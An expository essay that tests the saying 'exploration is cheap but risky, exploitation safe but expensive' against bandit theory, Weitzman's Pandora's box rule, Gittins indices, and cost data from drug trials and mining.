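# Is exploration cheap but risky, and exploitation safe but expensive?

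## What do exploration and exploitation mean, and what does the summary claim?

The exploration–exploitation trade-off is the choice between trying something new, which may turn out better, and using what has worked so far. A common example is a diner who can return to a favourite restaurant or try one that has just opened. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, call this the "restaurant problem" and point out that a diner can search too much and give up reliably good meals, or search too little and perhaps miss a better restaurant. Schulz, Bhui and colleagues, in *Exploration in the wild*, analysed 1,613,967 orders that 195,333 customers placed with a food delivery service. The customers explored with some skill. They tended to choose restaurants whose quality they were unsure of, and they used a restaurant's features to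 guess whether it would be good.

A common summary of the choice is that exploration is cheap but risky, while exploitation is safe but expensive. The summary has no obvious author, but the programmer Kent Beck says something similar about software development in *The Product Development Triathlon* (2016), which divides a product's life into explore, expand and extract phases. Exploring is "the risky search for a viable return on a viable investment", and since nobody can predict which idea will succeed, Beck recommends putting a little money into many unrelated experiments. By the extract phase, the business is predictable, and investing one euro brings back three.

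The resemblance is only partial. Beck tells teams to reduce the cost of experiments, which suggests that experiments aren't already cheap. Extraction is also where the money comes from. In *Canon 3X*, Beck's later restatement, income from established products pays the bills and funds the experiments. It is odd to call extraction expensive unless the word refers only to the investment and not to the return.

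### Exploring and exploiting

Researchers do not agree on what counts as exploring. *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff* (Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues, 2015) describes three ways of defining it in research on people and animals. Biologists who study foraging mostly define it by behaviour, so a hummingbird that stays in its patch of flowers is exploiting, and one that moves between patches is exploring. In reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward, exploiting usually means taking the option with the highest estimated value, and exploring means taking another option, either at random or because its value is uncertain. Other researchers define the terms by whether the chooser gets information or reward. Some experiments separate the two completely. In an "observe-or-bet" task, a participant can watch which of two lights comes on and earn nothing, or bet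 on a light and earn money without finding out which one came on.

The same behaviour can count as exploration or exploitation, depending on the definition. In one popular experiment, people sample two options as often as they like, without consequence, and then make one final choice that counts. Hills and Hertwig call all of the sampling pure exploration because it yields only information. Gonzalez and Dutt found that people alternate between the options less and less as they sample, and concluded that they gradually shift from exploring to exploiting well before the final choice.

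Exploration and exploitation are best defined here by purpose, because the summary is about why someone would choose one over the other. Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn its value, and exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on present knowledge. A diner who tries a new restaurant to find out whether it is good is exploring, but one who goes there because her favourite is closed is not, even though she learns just as much. A choice can also be both. If glowing reviews make the new restaurant look like the best option, going there both uses the reviews and tests them. This overlap is one reason to follow Mehlhorn and colleagues in treating exploration and exploitation as points on a continuum.

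### Bandits, regret, horizon and ruin

Mathematicians study the trade-off through the bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a version in which a gambler faces several machines, or "arms", each with its own average payoff, which she does not know. Every round she puts a coin into one machine and sees only what that machine pays, so she can learn about an arm only by playing it. The original motivation was clinical trials, which Thompson had in mind in 1933, with treatments as the arms and each new patient as a turn.

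The standard measure of her performance is regret, the payoff she loses compared with choosing the best arm every time. Write $\Delta_i$ for the gap between the average payoff of the best arm and that of arm $i$, and $T_i(n)$ for the number of times she has played arm $i$ after $n$ rounds. Her regret is then

$$R_n = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[T_i(n)],$$

that is, each arm's shortfall multiplied by the number of turns she can expect to spend on it, added up over all the arms. (Strictly, this is "pseudo-regret". It compares her with the arm that is best on average, which may differ from the arm that happened to pay most during her particular run.)

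Whether exploring is worthwhile depends heavily on the horizon, which is the number of choices still to come. Suppose the favourite restaurant averages 7 points of enjoyment out of 10, and the new one is either an 8 or a 5, which a single meal will reveal. If it is a 5, trying it once loses 2 points. If it is an 8, never trying it loses 1 point per dinner for as long as the diner stays in town, so regret can accumulate from exploiting as well as from exploring. With $n$ dinners left, counting tonight's, trying the new restaurant gives more enjoyment on average whenever the chance that it is an 8 is above $2/(n+2)$. That threshold is two in three on the last night in town and one in sixteen with thirty dinners left.

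These calculations leave out ruin, an outcome that ends all further choice, as bankruptcy does for an investor and death does for anyone. In the basic bandit problem, the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and play always continues to the last round, whatever the gambler does. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) adds the possibility of ruin by giving the gambler a starting budget. Wins add to the budget, losses subtract from it, and the game stops in the first round that leaves it at zero or below.

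A gambler can be ruined even if she always picks the best arm. Suppose she starts with three units and wins or loses one each round, and the best arm wins 60 per cent of the time. Every arm then loses at least 40 per cent of the time, so whichever arms she picks, she has at least a 6.4 per cent chance (0.4 cubed) of losing everything in the first three rounds. Ruin in this model comes from accumulated losses, whereas outside it a single choice, such as eating a poisonous mushroom, can be fatal.

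### Four claims in one sentence

The summary packs four claims together:

- Exploring is cheap.
- Exploring is risky.
- Exploiting is safe.
- Exploiting is expensive.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Reading a menu in a restaurant window is cheap and carries almost no risk. Testing a new surgical procedure on patients is both risky and expensive. A smoker's usual brand is predictable and costs little per cigarette, but it is not safe.

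People use the summary as advice, and they then take it to mean that exploration is cheap and exploitation is safe in absolute terms. People who believe that staying put is safe have no reason to check whether it still is, and they won't budget for experiments if they believe experiments are cheap. The summary could also be read as only a comparison, in which exploring costs less than exploiting and carries more risk. That claim is more modest and easier to defend.

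### What "cheap" can mean

In the plainest sense, exploration is "cheap" if each trial takes little money, energy or time. Trying the new restaurant is not cheaper in this sense, because dinner there costs about the same as anywhere else. A trial can also take mental effort. Because people have limited memory, time and capacity for inference, *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* examines whether they avoid some uncertain options to conserve these resources.

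Bandit theory uses "cost" in a different sense, to mean the payoff forgone. Morishita and Suzuki define the direct cost of exploring as the immediate benefit that the best known option would have given. Exploring can be costly in one sense and not in the other. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease with a test of skin creams. The patients in the medical trial are also the people who need the cure, so every wrong treatment counts as a loss. The cream maker tests first and sells later, so a bad formula costs no more during testing than a good one, and only the quality of the cream finally sold matters.

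Whether exploring forgoes any payoff depends on whether the chooser must take an option to learn about it. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024) write in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* that with a slot machine, "one must pay to learn the outcome". But an investor can study a company without owning its shares, and a government can assess a policy it has not adopted. In their model, the decision-maker can put her money into one project and direct her attention to another. Exploring then costs her no income, but it uses attention that she could have given to the other project.

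The total cost of exploration is the cost of each trial multiplied by the number of trials needed to learn anything, so a low cost per trial does not guarantee a low total. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a case where the total rises as the cost per trial falls. When two options are closer in value, each wrong choice costs less, but the whole search costs more because it takes so many more trials to tell them apart.

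The summary mixes these senses. People who call exploration cheap and exploitation expensive tend to compare the outlay on one small trial, such as a single meal or a prototype, with the total outlay on a long commitment, such as ten years of dinners or a factory. The difference comes from the size of the commitment, and it would remain if the small one were familiar and the large one were new. The contrast reverses if we measure payoff forgone instead. Exploitation means taking the option that looks best on present knowledge, so by the chooser's own estimate it forgoes nothing at the time, and no other option forgoes less. Any loss appears only later, if a better option was available all along.

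### What "risky" can mean

"Risky" is just as ambiguous. It may mean only that the new option will probably disappoint, which is often true but often a poor reason to avoid it. If the restaurant across the road has one chance in ten of being an 8, it will disappoint the diner nine times out of ten, but with thirty dinners ahead, trying it still gains 1.2 points on average.

"Risky" may instead mean that outcomes vary widely, whatever their average, or that ruin is possible. Specialists distinguish between these meanings. In their review of earlier work, Riou and colleagues list bandit methods that weigh an arm's average payoff against its variance, and others that use value at risk, a measure of how bad the worst few per cent of outcomes get. They treat the probability of ruin as separate from both measures.

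In the summary, "risky" usually has the milder meaning that the new thing may well disappoint. "Safe" is supposed to mean the opposite, but it also implies something much stronger, that nothing terrible will happen to someone who sticks with the familiar. A record of steady results is evidence that the next result will be much like the last, but it provides little evidence about the chance of a rare catastrophe that has not happened yet.

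### March's account of the two kinds of return

The best-known comparison of the two comes from the organisation theorist James March. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), he wrote that the returns to exploitation are "positive, proximate, and predictable", while those to exploration are "uncertain, distant, and often negative". His example is that basic research has less certain results than product development, takes longer to show them, and spreads its benefits more widely, so whoever paid for it may not be the one who gains.

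March's account of risk largely matches the summary's. "Often negative" fits the sense in which a new option will probably disappoint, and "uncertain" fits the sense in which outcomes vary, but neither phrase implies ruin. March also uses "distant", which the summary leaves out. Distance matters because of the horizon, since a return that arrives in ten years is worth nothing to a firm that will close in five. His "predictable" is also narrower than "safe", because he argues in the same paper that organisations which only exploit tend to get stuck with inferior practices.

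He also gives a reason not to treat variability as a defect. In his model of firms competing to finish first, a firm with a single rival needs only a better average, and the spread of its results makes no difference. The spread matters more as the number of rivals grows, because the winner among many is likely to have an extreme result. A firm trying to avoid last place wants less spread.

March does not support the summary's claim that exploration is cheap and exploitation expensive. He writes that the two activities "compete for scarce resources", so an hour or a dollar spent on one cannot be spent on the other. Organisations that only explore bear the costs of experimentation and see few of its benefits. Exploring also slows improvement at what the organisation already does. The basic bandit problem omits this loss because playing an arm more often does not change what it pays. Because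 practice makes exploitation more rewarding, the familiar activity tends to become better value over time.

Other writers also broadly agree with the summary about risk but offer little support for its claims about cost. *The role of exploration and exploitation in primate communication* reports that exploitation is "generally considered a safer route". Mehlhorn and colleagues likewise contrast the risk of a new option with the safety of a known one, but they add that longer exploration takes more time and effort. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, reverses the summary's claims about cost. She writes that exploitation lets people accumulate resources, while exploration "is expensive and requires resources to support you while you explore". Her examples are a corporate research division, which head office has to subsidise, and childhood, which parents subsidise.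 Both are long periods of exploration, and she is referring to their total cost. A single experiment or afternoon of play may still cost almost nothing.

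## When is exploring cheap and committing expensive?

The idea that exploring is cheap and committing is expensive fits best where a small trial comes before a large commitment. A mining company drills a few holes before it builds a mine, and a drug company tests a compound on about a hundred people before testing it on nearly two thousand. Economists call this staged investment. After each stage, the company looks at the results and either pays for the next stage or stops, losing only what it has spent so far.

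The option to continue a project is worth money even to a company that may never use it. A stock option gives an investor the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. Economists call the same kind of right over a physical project a "real option". Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will earn either 160 or 20, with equal chances. It earns 90 on average, so a company that builds it straight away loses 10 on average. But if a pilot plant costing 5 would show which amount the factory will earn, the company can build it only if the answer is 160. It then gains 60 half the time, for an average gain of 25 after paying for the pilot.

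### Clinical trials

Before a new drug goes on sale, it goes through laboratory and animal tests and then, usually, three phases of trials in people. Phase I mostly tests safety, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III checks this in a much larger group. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of each stage from data on thousands of trial contracts from 2000 to 2018. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) calculated how often drugs passed each stage between 2014 and 2023, using 10,954 development programmes. The table shows the costs from the first study and the pass rates from both.

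| Stage | Cost per candidate (millions of 2018 dollars) | Pass rate in the cost study | Pass rate, 2014–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 11.8 | 68.0% | no figure |
| Phase I | 7.1 | 60.2% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 21.0 | 35.9% | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 89.3 | 65.5% | 55.0% |
| Regulatory review | 2.6 | 88.3% | 91.8% |

A Phase III trial costs more than twelve times as much as a Phase I trial, but only because it enrols more patients, 630 on average compared with 51. The cost per patient is higher in Phase I, about $81,000 compared with $53,000.

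Testing drugs in stages saves a lot of money. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, 8.5 per cent of the candidates that enter laboratory testing reach the market. Putting one candidate through all five stages in the table costs $131.8 million, so a company that did this for every candidate would spend about $1.55 billion per approved drug. If it dropped each candidate at the first failure, it would spend an average of about $39 million per candidate, or roughly $450 million per approved drug.

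Most of the money spent developing drugs goes on drugs that fail. Sertkaya and colleagues put the direct cost of one successful drug at $172.7 million, including studies after approval. Adding the failures raises this to $515.8 million, and adding the cost of capital (the return the company could have earned by investing the money elsewhere) raises it to $879.3 million. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, found a similar pattern using company accounts and 38 drugs approved in 2019. The median drug cost $150 million directly, $193 million with the cost of capital, and $708 million with failures as well. The mean was $1.31 billion, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest.

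All these figures are rough. Published estimates of the median cost of a single Phase III trial range from $19 million to $200 million, according to *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations*.

The early stages are also less cheap than they look. Laboratory and animal tests account for 6.8 per cent of the money spent on a drug that succeeds. Their share rises to 27 per cent when the total includes failures, and to 40 per cent when it also includes the cost of capital. A company has to pay for many early tests to get one success, and it pays for them years before it sells anything. (The exact shares are uncertain, because Sertkaya and colleagues had to infer the cost of this stage from a ratio in earlier research.)

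Drug companies have tried to cut costs by dropping weak candidates before the larger trials. They increasingly use Phase I to look for early signs that a drug works, and Chancellor reports that the Phase I pass rate fell from over 75 per cent in 2006–08 to under 40 per cent in 2021–23. Good screening should raise the pass rates in Phases II and III, but those fell too. This doesn't prove the screening is useless, because companies may have already developed the easier drugs, as Chancellor suggests, which would lower success rates at every stage.

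*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates did not change from the previous year, while development times grew to match the longest of the past decade. The gap between one trial and the next lengthened by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), and every extra month adds to the cost of capital.

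Clinical trials support the summary less well than they first seem to. Phase III is the expensive stage, but it is still exploration, because the company runs it to find out whether the drug works. Exploitation starts when the drug goes on sale and begins to bring in money. The trials show that small experiments cost less than large ones and are worth running first.

### Prospecting and mines

Mining is a better example, because a company that builds a mine is committing to a deposit it has already studied. It begins with maps, surveys and samples, drills the places that look promising, studies whether a mine would be profitable, and only then starts construction.

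Very few prospects get that far. Resources Victoria's *What Does Minerals Exploration Involve* (2020) cites figures from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, that 500 to 1,000 early explorations lead to 100 targets for advanced exploration, ten development projects and one working mine. *Mineral Exploration Lifecycle*, from AME, an association of mineral explorers in British Columbia, puts the odds at one in 10,000. These are rules of thumb, and they depend on what counts as a success. Economists at the Colorado School of Mines, cited in Mines Magazine, estimated that 1,000 investigations produce perhaps one profitable mine, but that finding a gold deposit of four million ounces or more takes about 10,000. The odds also depend on location. Evolution Mining's *The Exploration Process* puts the chance that a prospect becomes a reserve (roughly, ore worth mining) below 1 per cent on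 new ground and above 5 per cent near known deposits.

Early-stage mineral exploration is cheap by the industry's standards. Junior explorers, the small companies that specialise in finding deposits, spent an average of $400,000 each on it in 2025, according to S&P Global's *World Exploration Trends 2026* (2026). Finding a significant deposit costs much more. MinEx Consulting's *Mineral Deposit Exploration* (2025) puts worldwide exploration spending at about $17 billion a year and the number of significant discoveries at 70 to 90, or around $200 million per discovery. Fewer than half of all discoveries become mines, according to MinEx Consulting's *The fingerprint of a successful discovery* (2025), so the industry spends more than $400 million on exploration for every mine it opens.

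Construction then costs far more than exploring any single prospect did. A large copper mine can cost several billion dollars. The International Energy Agency's *Outlook for key minerals* estimates that mining the minerals used in energy technologies will require about $500 billion of new capital by 2040, even if governments adopt no new policies. The report also finds that new projects are becoming more capital-intensive as ore quality declines.

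Exploitation is expensive here in the sense that a company has to spend a lot before a mine earns anything. If the mine earns less than expected, the company can't get most of that money back, because it can't move or resell the shafts and tunnels. But the company builds only if it expects to earn more than it spends, so if its estimates are right, the mine makes a profit overall.

But the cost of capital weighs most heavily on exploration, because companies spend that money first. S&P Global finds that deposits take an average of 16 years to go from discovery to production. If investors want 8 per cent a year, every dollar spent by the time of discovery has to be worth about $3.40 when the mine opens.

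The long wait may help explain why companies have been cutting back on exploring new places. Companies budgeted $12.4 billion for exploration in 2025, according to S&P Global, whose total is lower than MinEx's because it counts company budgets. A record low of 21 per cent went to searches for entirely new deposits, compared with an average of 49 per cent in 1997–2000. A record 45 per cent went to exploration at and around existing mines, which is less risky and pays off sooner. S&P Global also blames high interest rates, which left junior companies short of money for early exploration.

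Careful staging doesn't remove all the risk from the last step. MinEx Consulting looked at 250 copper and gold projects that had reached the study stage and found that 52 per cent had stalled. Half of the stalled projects had poor economics, and the other half had run into environmental, social or governance problems that drilling can't reveal, such as trouble with local communities.

Offshore oil is an exception because exploring is itself expensive. Companies can survey the rock under the seabed with sound waves, but they have to drill to find out whether it holds enough oil to be worth producing, and a single exploration well in deep water can cost more than $100 million. Shell gave up exploring off Alaska in 2015, after spending about $7 billion there, when its well found too little oil and gas to develop.

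### Why so much failure is acceptable

A mining company can make money even if only one prospect in a thousand leads to a mine, because a failed prospect costs only what the company spent on looking at it. If each look costs $400,000, the company spends $400 million on average for each mine it finds, and it makes money if the mine is worth more than that after construction costs. After each failure, the company still has its other prospects and its existing mines.

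The engineering consultancy SRK describes the aim of its *Project Murchison unified exploration model* as directing resources towards the one good prospect in a thousand and "walking away from the 999 sooner". A company that recognises failures earlier spends less on each one, so it can afford more of them.

### Weitzman's rule

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a version of the problem of which option to try first, which economists now call Pandora's problem. Pandora has several closed boxes. She knows what prizes each might contain and how likely they are, but she has to pay a fee to open a box and see which prize is inside. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, keeping the best prize she has found.

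The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of boxes, but Weitzman proved that she needs only one number for each box, its reservation value $z$. If $X$ is the unknown prize and $c$ is the fee, then $z$ solves

$$c = \mathbb{E}[\max(X - z,\, 0)].$$

Suppose Pandora already has a prize worth $z$. If the box contains something better, she gains $X - z$ by opening it. Otherwise, she keeps what she has and gains nothing. The reservation value is the value of $z$ at which her average gain from opening the box equals the fee. She should open the box if her current prize is worth less than this, but not if it is worth more.

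Weitzman's rule is to open the boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stop once the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed.

Suppose there are two boxes, and each costs 5 to open. Box A certainly contains 50. Box B contains 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so its average prize is 40. For A, the equation is $5 = 50 - z$, which gives $z = 45$. For B, it is $5 = 0.4(100 - z)$, which gives $z = 87.5$. Pandora should therefore open B first, even though it has the lower average prize and will probably be empty.

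If she opens B and finds 100, she stops. If she finds nothing, she pays another 5 and takes the 50 from A. Her expected net payoff is

$$-5 + 0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times (50 - 5) = 62.$$

If she opens A first, she has 50 in hand, which is less than B's reservation value of 87.5, so she should go on to open B as well. She then ends up with 100 or 50, having paid both fees:

$$-5 - 5 + 0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 50 = 60.$$

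She ends up with the same prize whichever box she opens first. The difference of 2 is the fee she saves by starting with B, because 40 per cent of the time she doesn't have to open A. Opening only A would give her 45, and opening only B would give her 35.

A proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, described in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), can be used to check that no other plan does better than 62. It replaces each prize with a "deferred value", the smaller of the prize and the box's reservation value. No plan can earn more on average than the expected value of the largest deferred value. Here A's deferred value is always 45, while B's is 87.5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise zero. The expected value of the larger one is $0.4 \times 87.5 + 0.6 \times 45 = 62$, which is what Pandora gets on average by starting with B.

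In Weitzman's own, even more lopsided example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves the company either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and less variable, with a higher average saving and a better worst case. Yet the company should develop omega first, because at an interest rate of 10 per cent per period this gives an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. The difference is tiny, but the example shows that the most valuable option isn't always the best one to try first.

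The rule favours long shots because the reservation value doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. If the bad result in box B were 40 instead of zero, B would be worth more to Pandora, but its reservation value would still be 87.5. More variation among the high payoffs raises the reservation value. A box that paid 200 with probability 0.2 would have the same average prize as B, but its reservation value would be 175. Weitzman concludes that long shots with high payoffs "should be prime candidates for early investigation".

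A risky box still has to be cheap enough to open. For a box that contains either a prize $R$ with probability $p$ or nothing, Weitzman's formula for the reservation value becomes $z = R - c/p$ (as long as the box is worth opening), so a given fee lowers the value more when the chance of success is low. If B cost 25 to open, its reservation value would fall to 37.5. Pandora would then open A, take the 50 and leave B closed. An expensive offshore well is like this version of B.

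### What the rule assumes

A failed trial must do no damage beyond its cost. Suppose that box B, when empty, also does 30 worth of damage, as a failed well might if it leaked. Starting with B would then bring Pandora 44 on average, less than the 45 she would collect by opening only A. The rule still works for such damage if she adds the expected damage to the fee. But if the failure were fatal, she would also lose the chance to go back to A.

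The alternative must also still be there when she returns. If A disappeared whenever she opened B first, starting with B would be worth 35 instead of 62, but she could still get 60 by opening A first and keeping its prize while she tried B. Starting with B is better only if A has at least a 93 per cent chance of still being there afterwards. Companies often face this problem. A rival may buy the other deposit, or a patent may run out during the trials.

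Pandora must also be able to pay for one trial at a time and see the result before paying for the next. If she had to pay both fees in advance, she would get 60 whichever box she opened first, so starting with B would have no advantage. She must also be free to open the second box. If she could open only one, she should choose A, just as Weitzman's company should choose alpha if it could develop only one technology.

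Weitzman's model fits drugs and mines less closely here, because his boxes are rival projects, while Phases I to III are steps in a single project. The model also leaves out the option of abandoning a project halfway, which he thought "very hard to model well", though he expected something like the rule to hold in more realistic settings. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) extends the model so that Pandora can open some boxes only after others, as a company can run Phase III only after the earlier phases. This makes the best strategy much harder to find.

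Weitzman also assumes that Pandora has to open a box before she can take its prize. This is odd for box A, since she already knows what is in it. If she could take the 50 without paying the fee, she should still try B first, and her expected payoff would rise to 65. But with more boxes, the simple ranking can fail if she is allowed to take a prize without opening its box. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) describes an example by Doval with three boxes, in which no fixed order is best because Pandora should open the third box first and then choose which of the other two comes next based on its prize.

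Finally, the rule assumes that the decision-maker learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. In mining, a drill hole often provides information about the ground nearby, and a drug's failure may cast doubt on similar drugs. Weitzman thought such links would probably make a trial more attractive, since the decision-maker would learn about several options at once, but he could not turn this into a simple rule.

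## When is exploring itself expensive?

Pandora learns exactly what a box contains by opening it once, but most trials reveal much less. A patient who recovers on a new treatment might have recovered on the old one, and one good meal doesn't prove that a restaurant is good. When results depend partly on chance, learning anything may take many trials, so exploring can be expensive even if no trial does any lasting harm.

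### The cost of telling two options apart

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that some of this cost is unavoidable in the bandit problem. Suppose one treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and another cures 60 per cent, but the doctor knows neither figure. Each time she uses the worse treatment, she loses 0.1 of a cure on average. Over a long series of $T$ patients, her regret must grow at least as fast as

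$$\frac{\Delta}{I}\,\ln T,$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two cure rates and $I$ measures how easy the treatments are to tell apart. If the worse treatment has cure rate $p$ and the better one has cure rate $q$, then

$$I = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Here $I$ is about 0.0204, so the bound is about $4.9 \ln T$. For 10,000 patients, that is about 45 lost cures. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) gives the same result as a minimum number of trials. The doctor has to use the worse treatment about $\ln T / I$ times, or about 450 times in 10,000.

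The logarithm comes from the risk of abandoning the better treatment after bad luck. Suppose the doctor drops a treatment because it has cured only half of its first $n$ patients. If its true cure rate were slightly above 60 per cent, the probability of a result that bad would be roughly $e^{-nI}$. She would then give the wrong treatment to nearly every later patient, and her loss would be proportional to $T$. To keep the average loss small, she has to reduce the probability of this mistake to about $1/T$, which takes about $\ln T / I$ patients. Each extra patient cuts the probability by about 2 per cent, so she needs relatively few extra trials to guard against a much longer future. Going from 10,000 patients to a million raises the bound from 45 lost cures to 68.

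If the cure rates were 50 and 51 per cent, each wrong choice would lose a tenth as many cures on average, but the doctor would need about a hundred times as many trials, so the bound would rise to about $50 \ln T$.

Lai and Robbins also found a strategy that achieves this rate in the long run. The doctor mostly uses the treatment with the best record, but she regularly checks the others. For each one, she works out the highest cure rate that is plausible given its results so far, and tries it again if that figure is at least as high as the leader's estimated rate.

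The bound applies only to strategies that do well whichever treatment is better. A doctor who always uses the second treatment has no regret if it is the better one, but a lot if it isn't. Prior knowledge can also remove the need for endless checking. If the doctor knows the best treatment's cure rate but not which treatment it is, she can keep her total regret below a fixed limit, however many patients she sees.

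### Why the bound fails for short horizons

Lai and Robbins's result is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the number of choices grows without limit, so it can give impossible answers for short series. With 100 patients, $4.9 \ln T$ is about 23 lost cures, but a doctor who used the worse treatment every time would lose only 10. The formula exceeds the worst possible loss until there are about 275 patients. For cure rates of 50 and 51 per cent, it gives 460 lost cures in 10,000 patients, though the most anyone could lose is 100.

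The figure of 45 is not a strict minimum either. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) simulated a well-known strategy on six arms with success rates between 0.5 and 5 per cent. Its regret stayed far below the supposed lower bound except at extremely long horizons. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) reports that simulations consistently show this. The formula gives only the leading term, and the terms it leaves out can reduce regret considerably at realistic horizons.

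Garivier and colleagues divide the growth of regret into three phases. At first, the gambler knows so little that she plays all the arms about equally often, and regret grows almost linearly. In the second phase, she begins to see differences between the arms. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, when she is mostly confirming what she already knows. In practice she may never reach that phase, especially with many arms.

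The first phase can be long. If two treatments have cure rates of 50 and 51 per cent, Garivier and colleagues' result implies that any strategy that always uses the best treatment at least as often as random choice does will still give the worse one, on average, to at least a quarter of the first 600 patients.

### What an untried option is worth

Regret measures the reward lost by exploring, but a doctor also needs to know whether a particular trial is worth the loss. Gittins and Jones showed how to decide this in 1974 for a version of the bandit problem in which later rewards count for less. Many people had thought the problem hopeless. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) repeats a story about an eminent researcher who, when asked about a solution, replied that the problem "is not of such a nature that it *can* be solved".

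The solution gives each option a number, now called its Gittins index. For an untried treatment, this is the cure rate that a fully known treatment would need to have for the doctor to be indifferent between them, given that she can try the new one and switch back whenever she likes. If $r_t$ is the payoff at step $t$ and $\beta$ is the discount factor, the index is

$$G = \max_{\tau \geq 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t\right]},$$

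where $\tau$ is the time at which she gives up on the treatment, according to some plan that depends on its results. The index is the highest average payoff she can get from the treatment under any such plan.

A discount factor of 0.9 means that each payoff counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, point out that the same factor can also represent a 10 per cent chance, after each patient, that there will be no more. The doctor would then treat ten patients on average.

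Suppose she knows nothing about the new treatment and considers every cure rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely (a "uniform prior"). Her estimate is then 50 per cent. One simple plan is to drop the treatment if the first patient isn't cured, and otherwise to keep it for good. A first success would raise her estimate to two thirds. Under this plan, she expects to use the treatment on 5.5 patients, because she treats the first and, half of the time, an average of nine more. She expects to cure 3.5 of them, or 64 per cent. The best possible plan also lets her drop the treatment later, and gives an index of about 0.70, which is 0.20 above her estimate because she is uncertain about the cure rate.

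The premium depends heavily on how long the series is likely to last. The table gives the index for the same untried treatment at four discount factors. The first three values come from Katehakis and Derman's tables, and the last comes from *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015).

| Discount factor | Expected number of patients | Gittins index | Premium over 0.50 |
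|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

The premium shrinks as the future shortens because a discovery is useful only for later patients. If the doctor is about to treat her last patient, new information can't help anyone else, so the index equals her estimate of 0.50. With a very long future, the index depends mainly on how good the option might be. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, when payoffs follow a bell curve, the index of a very patient decision-maker approaches the highest average payoff that she still considers plausible.

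Suppose the doctor also has an old treatment that she knows cures 65 per cent of patients. At a discount factor of 0.9, she should try the new one because its index, 0.70, is above 0.65, although she expects to lose 0.15 of a cure on the first patient. If the new treatment fails, its index falls to 0.50 and she should return to the old one for good. If it succeeds, the index rises to 0.80 and she should continue. If it then fails on the second patient, the index falls to 0.63 and she should stop. Her estimate is then 50 per cent, as it was at the start, but she is less uncertain, so the premium is smaller.

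With several unknown treatments, the doctor can calculate each one's index separately and always use the treatment with the highest. This is far easier than planning for every combination of results. (Weitzman's reservation value is the Gittins index of a closed box.) The rule is exactly optimal only if the series has no fixed end and each payoff is discounted by the same factor relative to the one before. For a trial with a set number of patients it is an approximation, although *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) found it almost indistinguishable from the best strategy for two arms and short horizons.

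When Villar and colleagues simulated clinical trials, the bandit strategies gave more patients the better treatment than ordinary randomisation did, but those trials often had too little statistical power to show that the treatment was better. A doctor who quickly stops using a treatment that seems worse learns little more about it. If she has to convince a regulator, she must explore for longer, which means giving more patients the treatment that seems worse.

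### Many options and many dimensions

Having more options usually increases the losses from exploring, because the doctor has to rule out each inferior one separately. If one treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and nine others each cure 50 per cent, the Lai–Robbins bound is nine times as large as with only one inferior treatment. For a million patients, it rises from 68 lost cures to about 610. Combes and Proutiere (2014) note in *Unimodal Bandits* that when the options are unrelated, the lowest achievable regret grows in proportion to their number.

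But options are often related. If a 40-milligram dose of a drug does nothing, a 41-milligram dose probably won't do much either. *Lipschitz Bandits* (2014) shows that the lower bound on regret is smaller when we know that similar options have similar payoffs. The doctor can then rule out several doses by testing one.

The number of options grows fastest when a design has many parts that can vary independently. Each yes-or-no feature added to a product doubles the number of possible versions, so a product with 20 such features has 1,048,576. Testing them all at one a day would take nearly 2,900 years.

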